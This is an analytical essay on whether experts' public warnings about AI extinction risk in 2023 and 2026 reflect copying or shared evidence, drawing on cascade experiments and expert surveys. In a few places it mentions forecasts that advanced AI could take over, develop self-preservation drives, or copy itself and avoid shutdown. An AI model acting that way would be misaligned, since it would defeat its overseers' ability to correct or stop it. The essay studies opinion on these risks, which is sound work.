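The earlier figures for Hinton, Amodei and Musk come from Scribner, who gives a date only for Hinton's. Hinton's September number is the bottom of his August range, so the break-in, the new model and Coxon's resignation had not visibly raised his estimate. According to International Business Times, he was judging whether 10% was reasonable, and that figure is similar to the one Hubinger had just posted. Hinton had told CNN in August that such figures are wild guesses. He most likely spoke that week because the BBC asked him. After a resignation goes viral, reporters call well-known people who are already worried, and their answers look like a wave of concern.

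### What changed Christiano's mind

Christiano is the clearest case of someone whose belief changed, and it changed on one point. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) calls him a longstanding believer and notes that he wrote a well-known safety paper with Amodei in 2016. In *My views on "doom"*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Later that year, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he told Patel there was a 15% chance of very advanced AI by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040.

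By November 2026, Paul Christiano thought that without any slowdown there was a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year. thezvi (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano's picture is close to the one he might have given in 2016.

Christiano's overall estimate of the chance of an AI takeover may not have changed much. In Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the chance is something like a coin flip, but only if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they will do better. His 2023 estimate of 22% covered every way that events might go, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

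*After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns*, published by Mint, reports that the two men's statements came less than a day apart. That timing alone doesn't show that Christiano was following Coxon. He was explaining a board appointment, which OpenAI must have begun arranging well before Coxon resigned. He attributed his change of view to the recent trajectory of capabilities and the continuing difficulty of alignment, and he cited the summer's incidents as public evidence. He had published little in recent years and worked at the US government's AI agency from 2024 to 2026, so his view could have changed at any point in that time.

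Hubinger may have changed his view in the same way, since he wrote that self-improvement was "happening faster than we thought". Hinton and Bengio had described something similar in 2023. In both bursts, the belief that demonstrably changed was about how soon powerful AI would arrive, and people who build or test models have private signals about that. Nothing in the sequence shows that any of these people newly concluded that a superintelligence would be lethal, which is the part of the argument for which they have the least evidence of their own.

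This counts against an information cascade as the explanation of the September burst, at least among the people named in the news. A cascade requires followers who would not have endorsed the claim without the crowd, and nobody who spoke after Coxon clearly fits that description. Zhang's version also fits poorly. In his model the best-informed person moves first, but the first to speak that week was a 27-year-old whose colleague Samuel Marks wrote that concern at Anthropic rises with seniority. However, senior people had more to lose by speaking, which the model leaves out, and some had already spoken in earlier years. The pattern looks more like people voicing beliefs they already held when others were listening.

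The method is biased towards this finding, though. We can look up Hinton's earlier odds because he was already well known for worrying about AI. An engineer who first became frightened in September, perhaps because Hubinger was, would have no earlier estimate on record, and reporters would be unlikely to ask her for one. If there was a cascade, this test probably misses the people who followed it.

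### Too much evidence, too close together

The September dates are also too close together to separate the effect of evidence from that of other endorsements. Amodei's essay came nine days after the release of Astra, four days after Coxon's resignation and three days after Christiano's statement. Any of these could have prompted the essay, but it may also have been underway already, since a chief executive's policy essay probably takes longer than a week to prepare.

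An endorsement's closeness to an evidence event means little when there are so many such events. Between the middle of July and early September there were two disclosures about the break-in, a report on it by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the release of Astra. A day picked at random between 16 July and 12 September had a better than even chance of falling within nine days after one of the four. So even if people who respond to evidence always did so within nine days, an endorsement in that window would favor a response to evidence over unrelated timing by a likelihood ratio of less than 2. It would be even weaker evidence against copying, because other endorsements were arriving in the same days.

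The organisers of the July letter could resolve part of this if they recorded when each person signed. A steady climb through early July would rule out the break-in as the cause of those signatures. A jump on the day of OpenAI's disclosure, at companies where few people had yet signed, would be hard to explain by copying. Copying would be hard to avoid as an explanation if signatures at each company rose sharply only after a senior name appeared there, with no news that day.

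## Whether people follow one another or the evidence

An experiment can separate the influence of other people's opinions from that of evidence, even when both arrive in the same weeks and their dates can't distinguish them. The experimenter can show people what others think without telling them anything new about AI, or give them new evidence without showing them other people's opinions. People in a cascade should respond to the opinions, while people relying on shared evidence should respond to the evidence.

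Applying this test outside the laboratory requires first sorting the public record into evidence and endorsement, and many documents contain both. Dawn Song's signature on the July letter was an endorsement, but her account of her own evaluations was evidence, at least for readers able to look them up. A workable rule is to count as evidence whatever a reader could check without trusting the writer, and the rest as endorsement. This rule disadvantages staff at AI laboratories, whose best evidence is often confidential. It also gives different results for different readers, because a colleague on the project can check things an outsider has to take on trust.

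### Following in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers know the truth and can observe how people behave when a cascade is possible. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, used two urns, one with two light balls and one dark ball, the other with two dark and one light. A die throw determined which urn was in use. Six people took turns privately drawing a ball, putting it back and announcing to everyone which urn they thought it came from. Each earned money for guessing correctly. A single draw pointed to the right urn two times in three.

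In Anderson and Holt's experiment, if the first two guesses agreed, the third person's best choice was to make the same guess, whatever she had drawn. Cascades formed in just over 70% of the rounds where the draws made one possible, and some led people to guess the wrong urn. Anderson and Holt could identify the followers because they had a record of every draw, but nobody has a similar record of the private evidence held by people who signed letters about AI.

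Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, measured what people would have done with a different signal. Participants set a cutoff before they saw their own signal, choosing one option if the signal fell above it and the other if it fell below. A person in a cascade sets a cutoff so extreme that no signal could change her choice, whereas some signals would change the choice of a person who merely happens to agree with the crowd. A researcher could similarly ask an AI laboratory employee which test result would have made her refuse to sign.

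Pressure to conform makes information cascades harder to identify. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the urn experiment and added a version that rewarded people for agreeing with each other. They observed substantial cascades in that version, but a participant could have gone along because earlier guesses were informative or because agreement was rewarded, and we can't tell which from her guess alone.

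People also follow less readily than the theory assumes. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 of these experiments. A rational person abandons her own signal once the odds that it is wrong pass 1 to 1, but the average participant waited until they passed 2 to 1. When following the others was the better choice, most people stuck with their own signal. In a working-paper version, Weizsäcker calculated that participants earned 53% of the available money in those situations, barely more than they would have by guessing.

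Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) disputed his estimates in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* In the abstract of the published version, they confirm that people depart from the rational rule, but by significantly less than he had found. FORRT reproduces this abstract under the same title in a catalogue of replications.

Even a modest reluctance to follow makes a crowd more informative. In the basic model with *p* = 0.6, Carol sees two endorsements and holds an unfavourable signal. The odds that her signal is wrong are 1.5 to 1, so a rational Carol endorses, but someone who needs odds of 2 to 1 to go against their own signal declines. If everyone had that threshold, and everyone knew it, a cascade would need a lead of three endorsements instead of two. After a hundred endorsements, the odds that the crowd was right would then be about 3.4 to 1 instead of 2.25 to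 1, or 77% instead of 69%.

This stubbornness may not carry over to AI. A participant who has just drawn a dark ball knows exactly what she saw and how far to trust it. A researcher whose private signal is a feeling that an argument doesn't quite work may give it up more easily, especially when someone famous disagrees with her.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested copying at a much larger scale in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On a website, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the songs. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

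The eight worlds started with the same songs and the same kind of listener but ended with different favourites. One song that ranked 26th among people who saw no counts finished first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still mattered. The songs that did best without counts rarely did badly with them, and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could finish almost anywhere.

Choosing a song has no correct answer, so the experiment doesn't measure how often copying leads people into error. But it suggests that if copying dominated opinion about AI, communities with little contact should have reached different conclusions even with the same public evidence. Similar conclusions in separate communities would therefore favour the explanation that people followed the evidence. Different conclusions are harder to interpret, because the communities may have begun with different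 assumptions.

### How much people should disagree

People who decide independently on weak evidence should rarely all agree. If a claim is true and twenty researchers judge it independently, each with a signal that is right 60% of the time, the chance that all twenty endorse it is 0.6^20, or about 4 in 100,000. In the basic cascade model, all twenty endorse it whenever the first two signals are favourable, which happens 36% of the time.

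| Endorsers out of 20 | Chance if all decide independently | Chance in the cascade model | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.004% | 36% | A cascade, by about 9,800 to 1 |
| 16 | 3.5% | 1.9% | Independence, by about 1.8 to 1 |
| 12 | 18% | 0.1% | Independence, by about 180 to 1 |

A nearly even split is strong evidence that people judged independently, because nobody in the model dissents once a cascade has begun. The figure of 180 to 1 is too high for real people, who sometimes ignore the crowd, as Weizsäcker's participants did. A lopsided majority, such as sixteen out of twenty, does little to distinguish the two explanations.

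Some of the survey evidence on AI falls in that uninformative range. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students who work on AI, and 77%, close to sixteen in twenty, agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They split much more evenly on stronger claims. 43% agreed that others generally overstate the catastrophic risks, and 51% expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation.

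Stated probabilities of catastrophe vary even more. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, and LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Less extreme estimates also differ widely. In spring 2023, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together eleven people concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, and asked them for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned group's median was 25% and the sceptics' was 0.10%.

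A single cascade doesn't explain opinion across the whole field, but weak independent signals don't explain such a large gap between concerned participants and sceptics either. If both groups had started at the same odds and received signals of precision 0.6, a typical concerned participant would need about fourteen more favourable signals, net of unfavourable ones, than a typical sceptic. The two groups probably started at different odds.

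When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to explain their views, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species after a more intelligent one arrived. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a collapse in human well-being, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, also traces much of the dispute about existential risk to different premises about cause and effect.

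A cascade could still have formed inside each camp. One sign would be too little disagreement among people who know each other. Field's safety researchers may be an example. They averaged 1.29 when asked whether people can always turn off AIs that misbehave, where 1 means strong disagreement, while the academics averaged 2.93. Most of the safety researchers had also attended the same fellowship in Cambridge.

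But their averages are consistent with answers from only seven people, at least six of whom must have disagreed with the statement. Seven independent people with 60% signals would produce a majority that large about 16% of the time. People who doubt that an off switch will work are also more likely to go into safety research. A larger survey of such a group would be useful, particularly if it asked each person how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against, as CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* proposes. Two people who both put the probability at 10% may answer those questions very differently.

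### What happens when people see each other's answers

A more direct check is to show people that others disagree and see whether they change their minds. Someone in a rational cascade ought to do so if she meets a group of well-informed people who independently reached the opposite view.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, arranged such a meeting in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months. They forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasons. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate predictions and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

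Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts began more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that neither group materially changed the other's views. This counts somewhat against the idea that the experts were in an information cascade, unless they thought the superforecasters knew nothing useful. It fits convergent evidence, but naive herders would be just as hard to persuade.

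Karger and colleagues suspect that the result reflects confirmation bias rather than careful reasoning, because nobody will be able to embarrass participants over a forecast for 2100. The strongest proponents of AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. A person who copies others but overestimates their worry will end up more worried than if she had known their actual views.

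The 2023 collaboration was a second attempt with fewer people and more time. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all domain experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

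| | Start | End | If both sides had weighted the two medians equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned median | 25% | 20% | About 1.8% |
| Sceptic median | 0.10% | 0.12% | About 1.8% |

The last column shows the geometric mean of the two groups' odds, one standard way to combine forecasts this far apart. The gap between the medians narrowed by a fifth in percentage points and by about 8% in log odds, which better reflect proportional changes in the sceptics' small probabilities.

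The project ran in April and May 2023, during the first burst of public endorsements. If people were following the endorsements, everyone's estimates should have risen over those weeks. But the sceptics' median hardly changed, and the concerned group's fell.

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The growing concern reassured them, because a world that takes a danger seriously is more likely to avoid it. A stated probability can therefore fall because endorsements are spreading, so checking whether p(doom) rises after a wave of endorsements could fail to detect copying.

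The same project also produced the best hint of copying in any of these experiments. Rosenberg and colleagues asked which future events would most change each participant's estimate. Although participants had largely ignored the opposing group's estimates, one of the most informative events for both groups was whether their own peers changed their minds. The researchers think this is probably because participants would take such a change as a sign that people they trust had learned something surprising, though they allow that it could be social pressure.

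A cascade inside a camp would begin with people changing their views because a friend did, but sensible people also do this when the friend is well informed. Whether it is a cascade depends on whether the friend was responding to new evidence or to another friend.

Twenty-two people is a tiny sample, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed strongly. People with firm views who volunteer for weeks of argument are not the most likely to copy a colleague. Failure to converge is not unique to AI either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars in general who worked with an opponent on a joint study. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was too complicated for either answer.

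A panel study from late 2025 was much larger and removed more of the social pressure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously and can revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's answers and reasons. In September 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. They could revise their ratings in October and November after seeing histograms of the panel's answers and other people's unsigned comments, and 214 of them answered in all three rounds.

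This design could measure copying well, but the paper's results section reports only the final ratings, not how far they moved between rounds, though the data are public. The final ratings show that the panel still disagreed about the most extreme outcomes after two rounds of feedback. Saeri and colleagues write that the experts "diverge sharply" on the probability of a catastrophe, and that they disagreed more about some risks than others, including misalignment and dangerous capabilities.

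Support for the panel's top concerns was also modest. Saeri and colleagues let each expert pick three top concerns from the full list, and 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. Random picking would have given every risk 12.5%. No risk dominated the vote as the top songs did in the music experiment, although the paper doesn't make clear whether the experts saw each other's picks before making their own.

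Some panellists argued with their colleagues' views. One dismissed a common explanation of AI bias as "a mere hand-waving argument", and another was surprised that so few people saw a danger to the arts. This is some sign of independent thinking, but the study's design makes it hard to infer independence from stable answers. The survey form came pre-filled with each person's earlier answers, so keeping them took no effort. For at least some questions, the feedback also included an AI-written summary of the comments, which gave its readers a common source of the kind Wang modelled.

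The panel isn't a random sample of AI experts. Of the 826 people the team invited directly or through colleagues, 20% completed the survey, and others put themselves forward. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than the experts who didn't take part. The survey counted losses of more than $100 billion as "catastrophic", a far lower threshold than extinction.

### Whether reasons change minds

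If people agree because of shared evidence, those who know the evidence should be more concerned than those who don't, and showing it to the uninformed should have some effect. Field tested both predictions. He asked participants how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research, including scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) and instrumental convergence (the idea that agents with very different aims will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on).

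The people who knew these ideas were more concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated and at −0.30 with the belief that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI. In his conclusion, Field calls the link between familiarity and concern strong, but correlations of this size mean that familiarity accounts for only 5% to 9% of the variation in those beliefs.

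He suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. Worry could also lead people to the literature, since worried people have more reason to read about AI safety. The safety researchers in the sample, who are both worried and well read, could account for some of the pattern.

Random assignment avoids this problem. Field gave each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had about the same effect as the news article.

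This is weak evidence that arguments don't matter. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. The final answers of two groups that size would have to differ by around 0.7 points on the five-point scale to be distinguishable from chance. Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading can detect somewhat smaller effects, but five minutes of reading is unlikely to have a large effect on a professional's view of her own field. Field also received replies from only about 10% of the 1,090 people he emailed.

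One of his results counts against the idea that everyone's concern goes back to the same few texts. While 51% of respondents expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the literature's name for the reasoning behind that prediction. The two groups must overlap, so at least one respondent in seven held the belief without knowing the standard argument for it. Some may have worked it out for themselves, while others may have picked it up from colleagues or films.

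The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration were also unmoved by theoretical arguments, but they told Rosenberg and colleagues that demonstrations would affect them. One of the project's best test questions was whether METR or a similar group would report, by 2030, that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a report would make the sceptics more worried, and the concerned group would become less worried if none appeared. On average, learning the answer should narrow the gap within a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

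That is a small step, but both sides named the same kind of public evidence and agreed on how it should change their views. People in a cascade have no particular reason to care about an evaluation result, except that it might be enough to end the cascade. The sceptics' preference for demonstrations also matches the reasons Hinton and Bengio gave for changing their minds.

### Groups that move in different circles

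Superforecasters are a useful comparison because they have less to gain from AI researchers' approval. If AI experts were mainly copying one another, superforecasters should have little reason to reach the same conclusions.

Superforecasters do share the experts' concern about moderately bad outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters may have deferred to the experts to some extent, but deference alone would not explain an estimate higher than the experts' own.

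The public had been hearing warnings from famous scientists and executives for three years, but still thought such an event only about half as likely as the specialists did. The warnings may have affected the public's mood, but they had not raised its estimates to the experts' level by June 2026.

The groups differ on more extreme claims, with superforecasters' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe this century about half the experts'. Similarly, in the music experiment, the best and worst songs ranked about the same across worlds, while the rankings of songs in the middle varied. People with separate social ties converge when the evidence is good and can differ more when it is weak. Different starting assumptions would produce the same pattern, though, so the gap isn't evidence that experts copy each other's views about extinction.

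The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts how their answers would depend on the speed of AI progress. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if capabilities advanced slowly up to 2030, and 10% if they advanced rapidly. Experts whose concern follows the evidence should give answers that vary with the speed of progress, as these do, although it is easier to adjust a forecast for a hypothetical scenario than to revise it when real evidence arrives.

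The survey closed on 10 June, five weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Asking the same people the same questions in August, before Coxon resigned, would have come close to separating the effect of the break-in from the effect of September's endorsements.

These comparisons include very few staff from frontier AI companies. Only nine experts on the Delphi panel listed such a company as their employer, and most of Field's respondents were academics. The best evidence against widespread copying therefore comes from people outside the companies, although company staff are the group most suspected of it.

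### Tracing claims to their sources

When experiments are impossible, an analyst can trace a claim back through the people who repeated it. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) did this for the claim that beta amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, damages muscle in people with one muscle disorder. He collected 242 papers and mapped the 675 citations between them that concerned the claim.

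Readers could follow 220,553 different chains of citations supporting the claim, but almost all of this apparent support came from very little data. Of the citations to papers with relevant data, 94% went to four papers that supported the claim, and 6% went to six papers whose data weakened or contradicted it. Greenberg also found authors who cited a hypothesis as established fact.

The same method would work on endorsements of AI risk. An analyst would trace each endorser's stated reason back to an observation, an original argument or a dead end. The number of separate end points is a better guide to how much weight the agreement deserves than the number of endorsers, because endorsers who rely on the same source share any errors in it and so count as fewer independent opinions.

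It also matters what each chain ends in. In September 2026, Musk's "Dario is right" rested on Amodei's essay and added no evidence. Christiano's statement rested on the summer's incidents and the pace of capabilities, which others could examine. Coxon's rested on three years inside two companies, which outsiders can't examine. If most chains ended in somebody else's opinion, the case for a cascade would be strong.

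Tracing a claim to its source can also show where an opinion is starting to be reported as fact. Saeri and colleagues caution that their percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the same study for general readers, states in a heading that 18 of 24 risk domains "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. The next sentence attributes the figure to the experts, but someone who copies only the heading will present their guess as a measurement. If a panellist in a later survey relies on that figure, they will be treating the earlier experts' opinion as evidence.

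Citations don't record what colleagues say to each other over lunch, and people don't always know where they got an idea. A worse problem is that most people who signed the July letter left only their names, with no comment that might explain how they came to their view.

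## Private opinion against public statements

An anonymous survey can show what researchers think in private. If they sounded worried in public but turned out to be calm in private, that would count against an information cascade, because people in a cascade believe what they say.

### Two kinds of gap

A hypothetical engineer has studied the arguments and run some tests, and on that evidence alone she would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%. Two colleagues at her laboratory, whose judgement she trusts as much as her own, both say 20%. She averages the three estimates in log odds, with equal weight, and arrives at about 10%. She tells a reporter 10%, and she would write the same figure on a secret ballot.

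The second engineer also gets 2% from her own evidence. She has listened to the same colleagues, thinks they are wrong, and still believes 2%. But people on her team see low numbers as a sign of carelessness, so she tells the reporter 10%. The third believes 10% but says 2% because her manager dislikes bad publicity.

| | Independent impression | All-things-considered belief | Public statement |
|---|---|---|---|
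| First engineer, persuaded by colleagues | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Second engineer, afraid of seeming careless | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Third engineer, afraid of her manager | 10% | 10% | 2% |

An ordinary anonymous survey measures the middle column. Comparing the answers with public statements shows that the second and third engineers are both falsifying their preferences. If many people on the second engineer's team do as she does, the team is in a reputational cascade. The first engineer's private opinion matches her public statements, so she looks like someone with strong evidence of her own.

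Deference can also make people sound calmer than they would if they relied only on their own evidence. Hinton may be an example, if he states lower odds than his personal assessment out of deference to colleagues who disagree. If many researchers did this, the stated odds across the field would be lower than their independent impressions, even with no one hiding anything.

### What researchers said in private, 2016 to 2024

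The longest record of private opinion comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has run four surveys of authors at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The fourth survey ran in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, in the middle of the second burst of endorsements. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes the fourth survey's methods and findings in some detail.

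| Survey | Question | Respondents | Response rate | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Chance that the effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 352, from two venues | 21% | 5% | – |
| June to August 2022 | The same | 738, from two venues | 17% | 5% | – |
| October 2023 | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 2,778 in the whole survey, from six venues | 15% | 5% | 16.2% |
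| October 2023 | The same, within 100 years | Random subset | | 5% | 14.4% |
| October 2023 | The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | Random subset | | 10% | 19.4% |
| December 2024 | The first of the 2023 extinction questions | 1,580 in the whole survey, from six venues | 10% | 10% | 18.3% |
| December 2024 | All three extinction questions pooled | 1,489 | | 10% | 18.2% |

The latest median of 10% is comparable with the 5% from October 2023, since both surveys used the same wording and the same six venues, but not strictly with the 5% from 2016, which came from a different question. However, the response rate fell from 15% to 10% between the last two surveys, and AI Impacts removed about 470 of the 2,052 people who replied to the later one because it had invited them by mistake.

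The rise was also smaller than the doubled median makes it look. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them say 10% or more. In the 2023 survey, that share ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% depending on the version of the extinction question, according to IFLScience. In December 2024 the pooled share was 51%. The share therefore rose by at most ten percentage points, and the mean rose by only about two.

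Changing a few words in the question also moved the median answer as far as fourteen months of news did. In 2023, people asked about a catastrophe caused by humans failing to control AI gave a median probability twice as high as people asked about AI catastrophe in general. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined.

The figure has already been overstated as people repeat it. On TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, described the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The question behind the figure also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose power.

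### Private estimates and public endorsements

The 2022 and 2023 surveys came before and after the first burst of public concern. In the summer of 2022, ChatGPT had not been released and hardly any prominent researchers had warned of extinction. By October 2023, the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement had all made headlines around the world. If researchers had been following these endorsements, their private estimates should have risen, but the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both surveys.

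The surveyed researchers did change their forecasts of progress. In 2022 they gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and a year later they moved that date up to 2047. Hinton, Bengio and Christiano likewise said they had changed their minds about timing.

Private concern rose slightly between October 2023 and December 2024, while public attention to extinction was fading. If people were copying public statements, we would expect roughly the opposite.

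The comparison has weaknesses. The median can stay at 5% even if many people who answer 1% or 20% change their estimates. Some researchers may also have lowered their estimates because the public warnings reassured them, as a few participants in the 2023 forecasting collaboration did, and this would hide any copying. The surveys are also poor evidence about the people who signed the July 2026 letter. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few staff from frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where it finds names.

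No survey of comparable size has followed the second burst, but a small one has. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted frontier development to slow or stop. Its figures match those of a survey by the news site Cybernews, which questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* explains that respondents had written or contributed to work on AI, including unreviewed preprints.

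More than four in ten of the 103 people surveyed gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. That is no higher than the AI Impacts figures for 2023 and 2024, even though this survey came right after September's wave of public warnings. With a sample this small, chance could shift the result by ten points in either direction, and the two surveys asked different questions, so this comparison could have missed a moderate rise, though probably not a large one.

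Researchers' views on what to do about the risk may have changed more. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked which global pace of AI development would make people most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose a slower pace, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. In the Cybernews survey, nearly 40% wanted to slow the most powerful models and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. The samples and questions differ too much for a precise comparison, but the gap of about twenty points is too large to be chance. Amodei and Altman changed their policy in the same direction in September, but gave no sign of having changed their estimates of the risk. People who already put the risk at 10% may have started asking for a slowdown because the summer's incidents made it seem urgent, or because so many executives had said it was possible.

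### The critics of the surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, was one of about 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take a survey in 2023. He read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that asking people for the probability of extinction already promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

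Researchers' answers look very different when the question is open-ended. RAi UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. But a researcher can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about something she expects to see next year. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The London survey measures what comes to mind first, and few people worry much about a remote risk, so it can't show that the stated probabilities are insincere.

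AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to the charge that framing biased the answers by noting that half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. Every respondent also answered two different types of question about outcomes like extinction. These precautions rule out an effect from a single odd phrase, but they don't address Dietterich's complaint that any question of this type suggests the answer should be well above zero.

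Non-response is a more serious problem. One reader, commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), suspected that many unconcerned researchers had never opened the survey. AI Impacts replies that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that participants were paid. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit partway in annoyance. The 15% response rate is also about normal for so large a mailing, and the London survey's rate was 4%.

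The best reply uses a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning that the subject had come up in a few conversations at most, have no strong reason to seek out or avoid the survey, and their median was also 5%. AI safety specialists therefore did not produce the headline figure, and at most about 10% of respondents described the subject as a particular interest.

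This protects the survey against overrepresenting worried people, but a committed doubter has probably thought about the subject a lot. AI Impacts knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions, and mentions a tiny informal poll in which such people made up roughly 10% of non-respondents. It considers that figure unlikely and expects the effect to be small in any case.

The effect would be substantial if all of those people were doubters. Of every 100 researchers invited in 2023, 15 answered and 85 did not, so 8.5, a tenth of the 85, would have refused because of their opinions. If all 8.5 would have given very low estimates, the median of the combined group would fall at the 22nd percentile of the answers received. At the response rate of December 2024, it would fall at the 5th percentile. These are worst cases based on a very poor estimate, but they show that the result depends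 heavily on a handful of people like Dietterich.

A change in who responds could also account for the recent rise. Suppose 46% of respondents in 2023 gave a probability of 10% or more, which is about the middle of the range for the three questions. The number of replies then fell by about a quarter. Even if no researcher changed their mind, the share would rise to 51% if replies from this group fell by 18% and replies from everyone else fell by 33%.

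The people who had hardly thought about the subject can't have taken their 5% from long exposure to AI safety circles, which counts against a cascade that spread through those circles. But they also have very little private evidence on the question. By 5% they may mean only that the chance is small and that they wouldn't rule it out. A thousand such answers would be sincere and largely independent of each other, but would still give an outsider almost no evidence about whether AI will cause extinction.

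### Whether people hid their concern

Half the researchers surveyed in the summer of 2022 privately gave a 5% chance or more to an outcome as bad as extinction, and almost none of them said so in public. Silence like this can come before many people reveal concerns they had been hiding, but it is preference falsification only if they wanted to speak and held back. Most of these researchers had probably never been in a conversation where their estimate would have been worth mentioning.

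Evidence that people held back their views has to come from the people themselves. The organisers of the 2023 statement on extinction evidently believed that people were holding back, since they kept the text to one sentence to make severe concerns easier to voice. Several hundred scientists then signed, as one would expect if they had been waiting for a safe opportunity. However, someone with only a vague worry could also easily sign such a short text.

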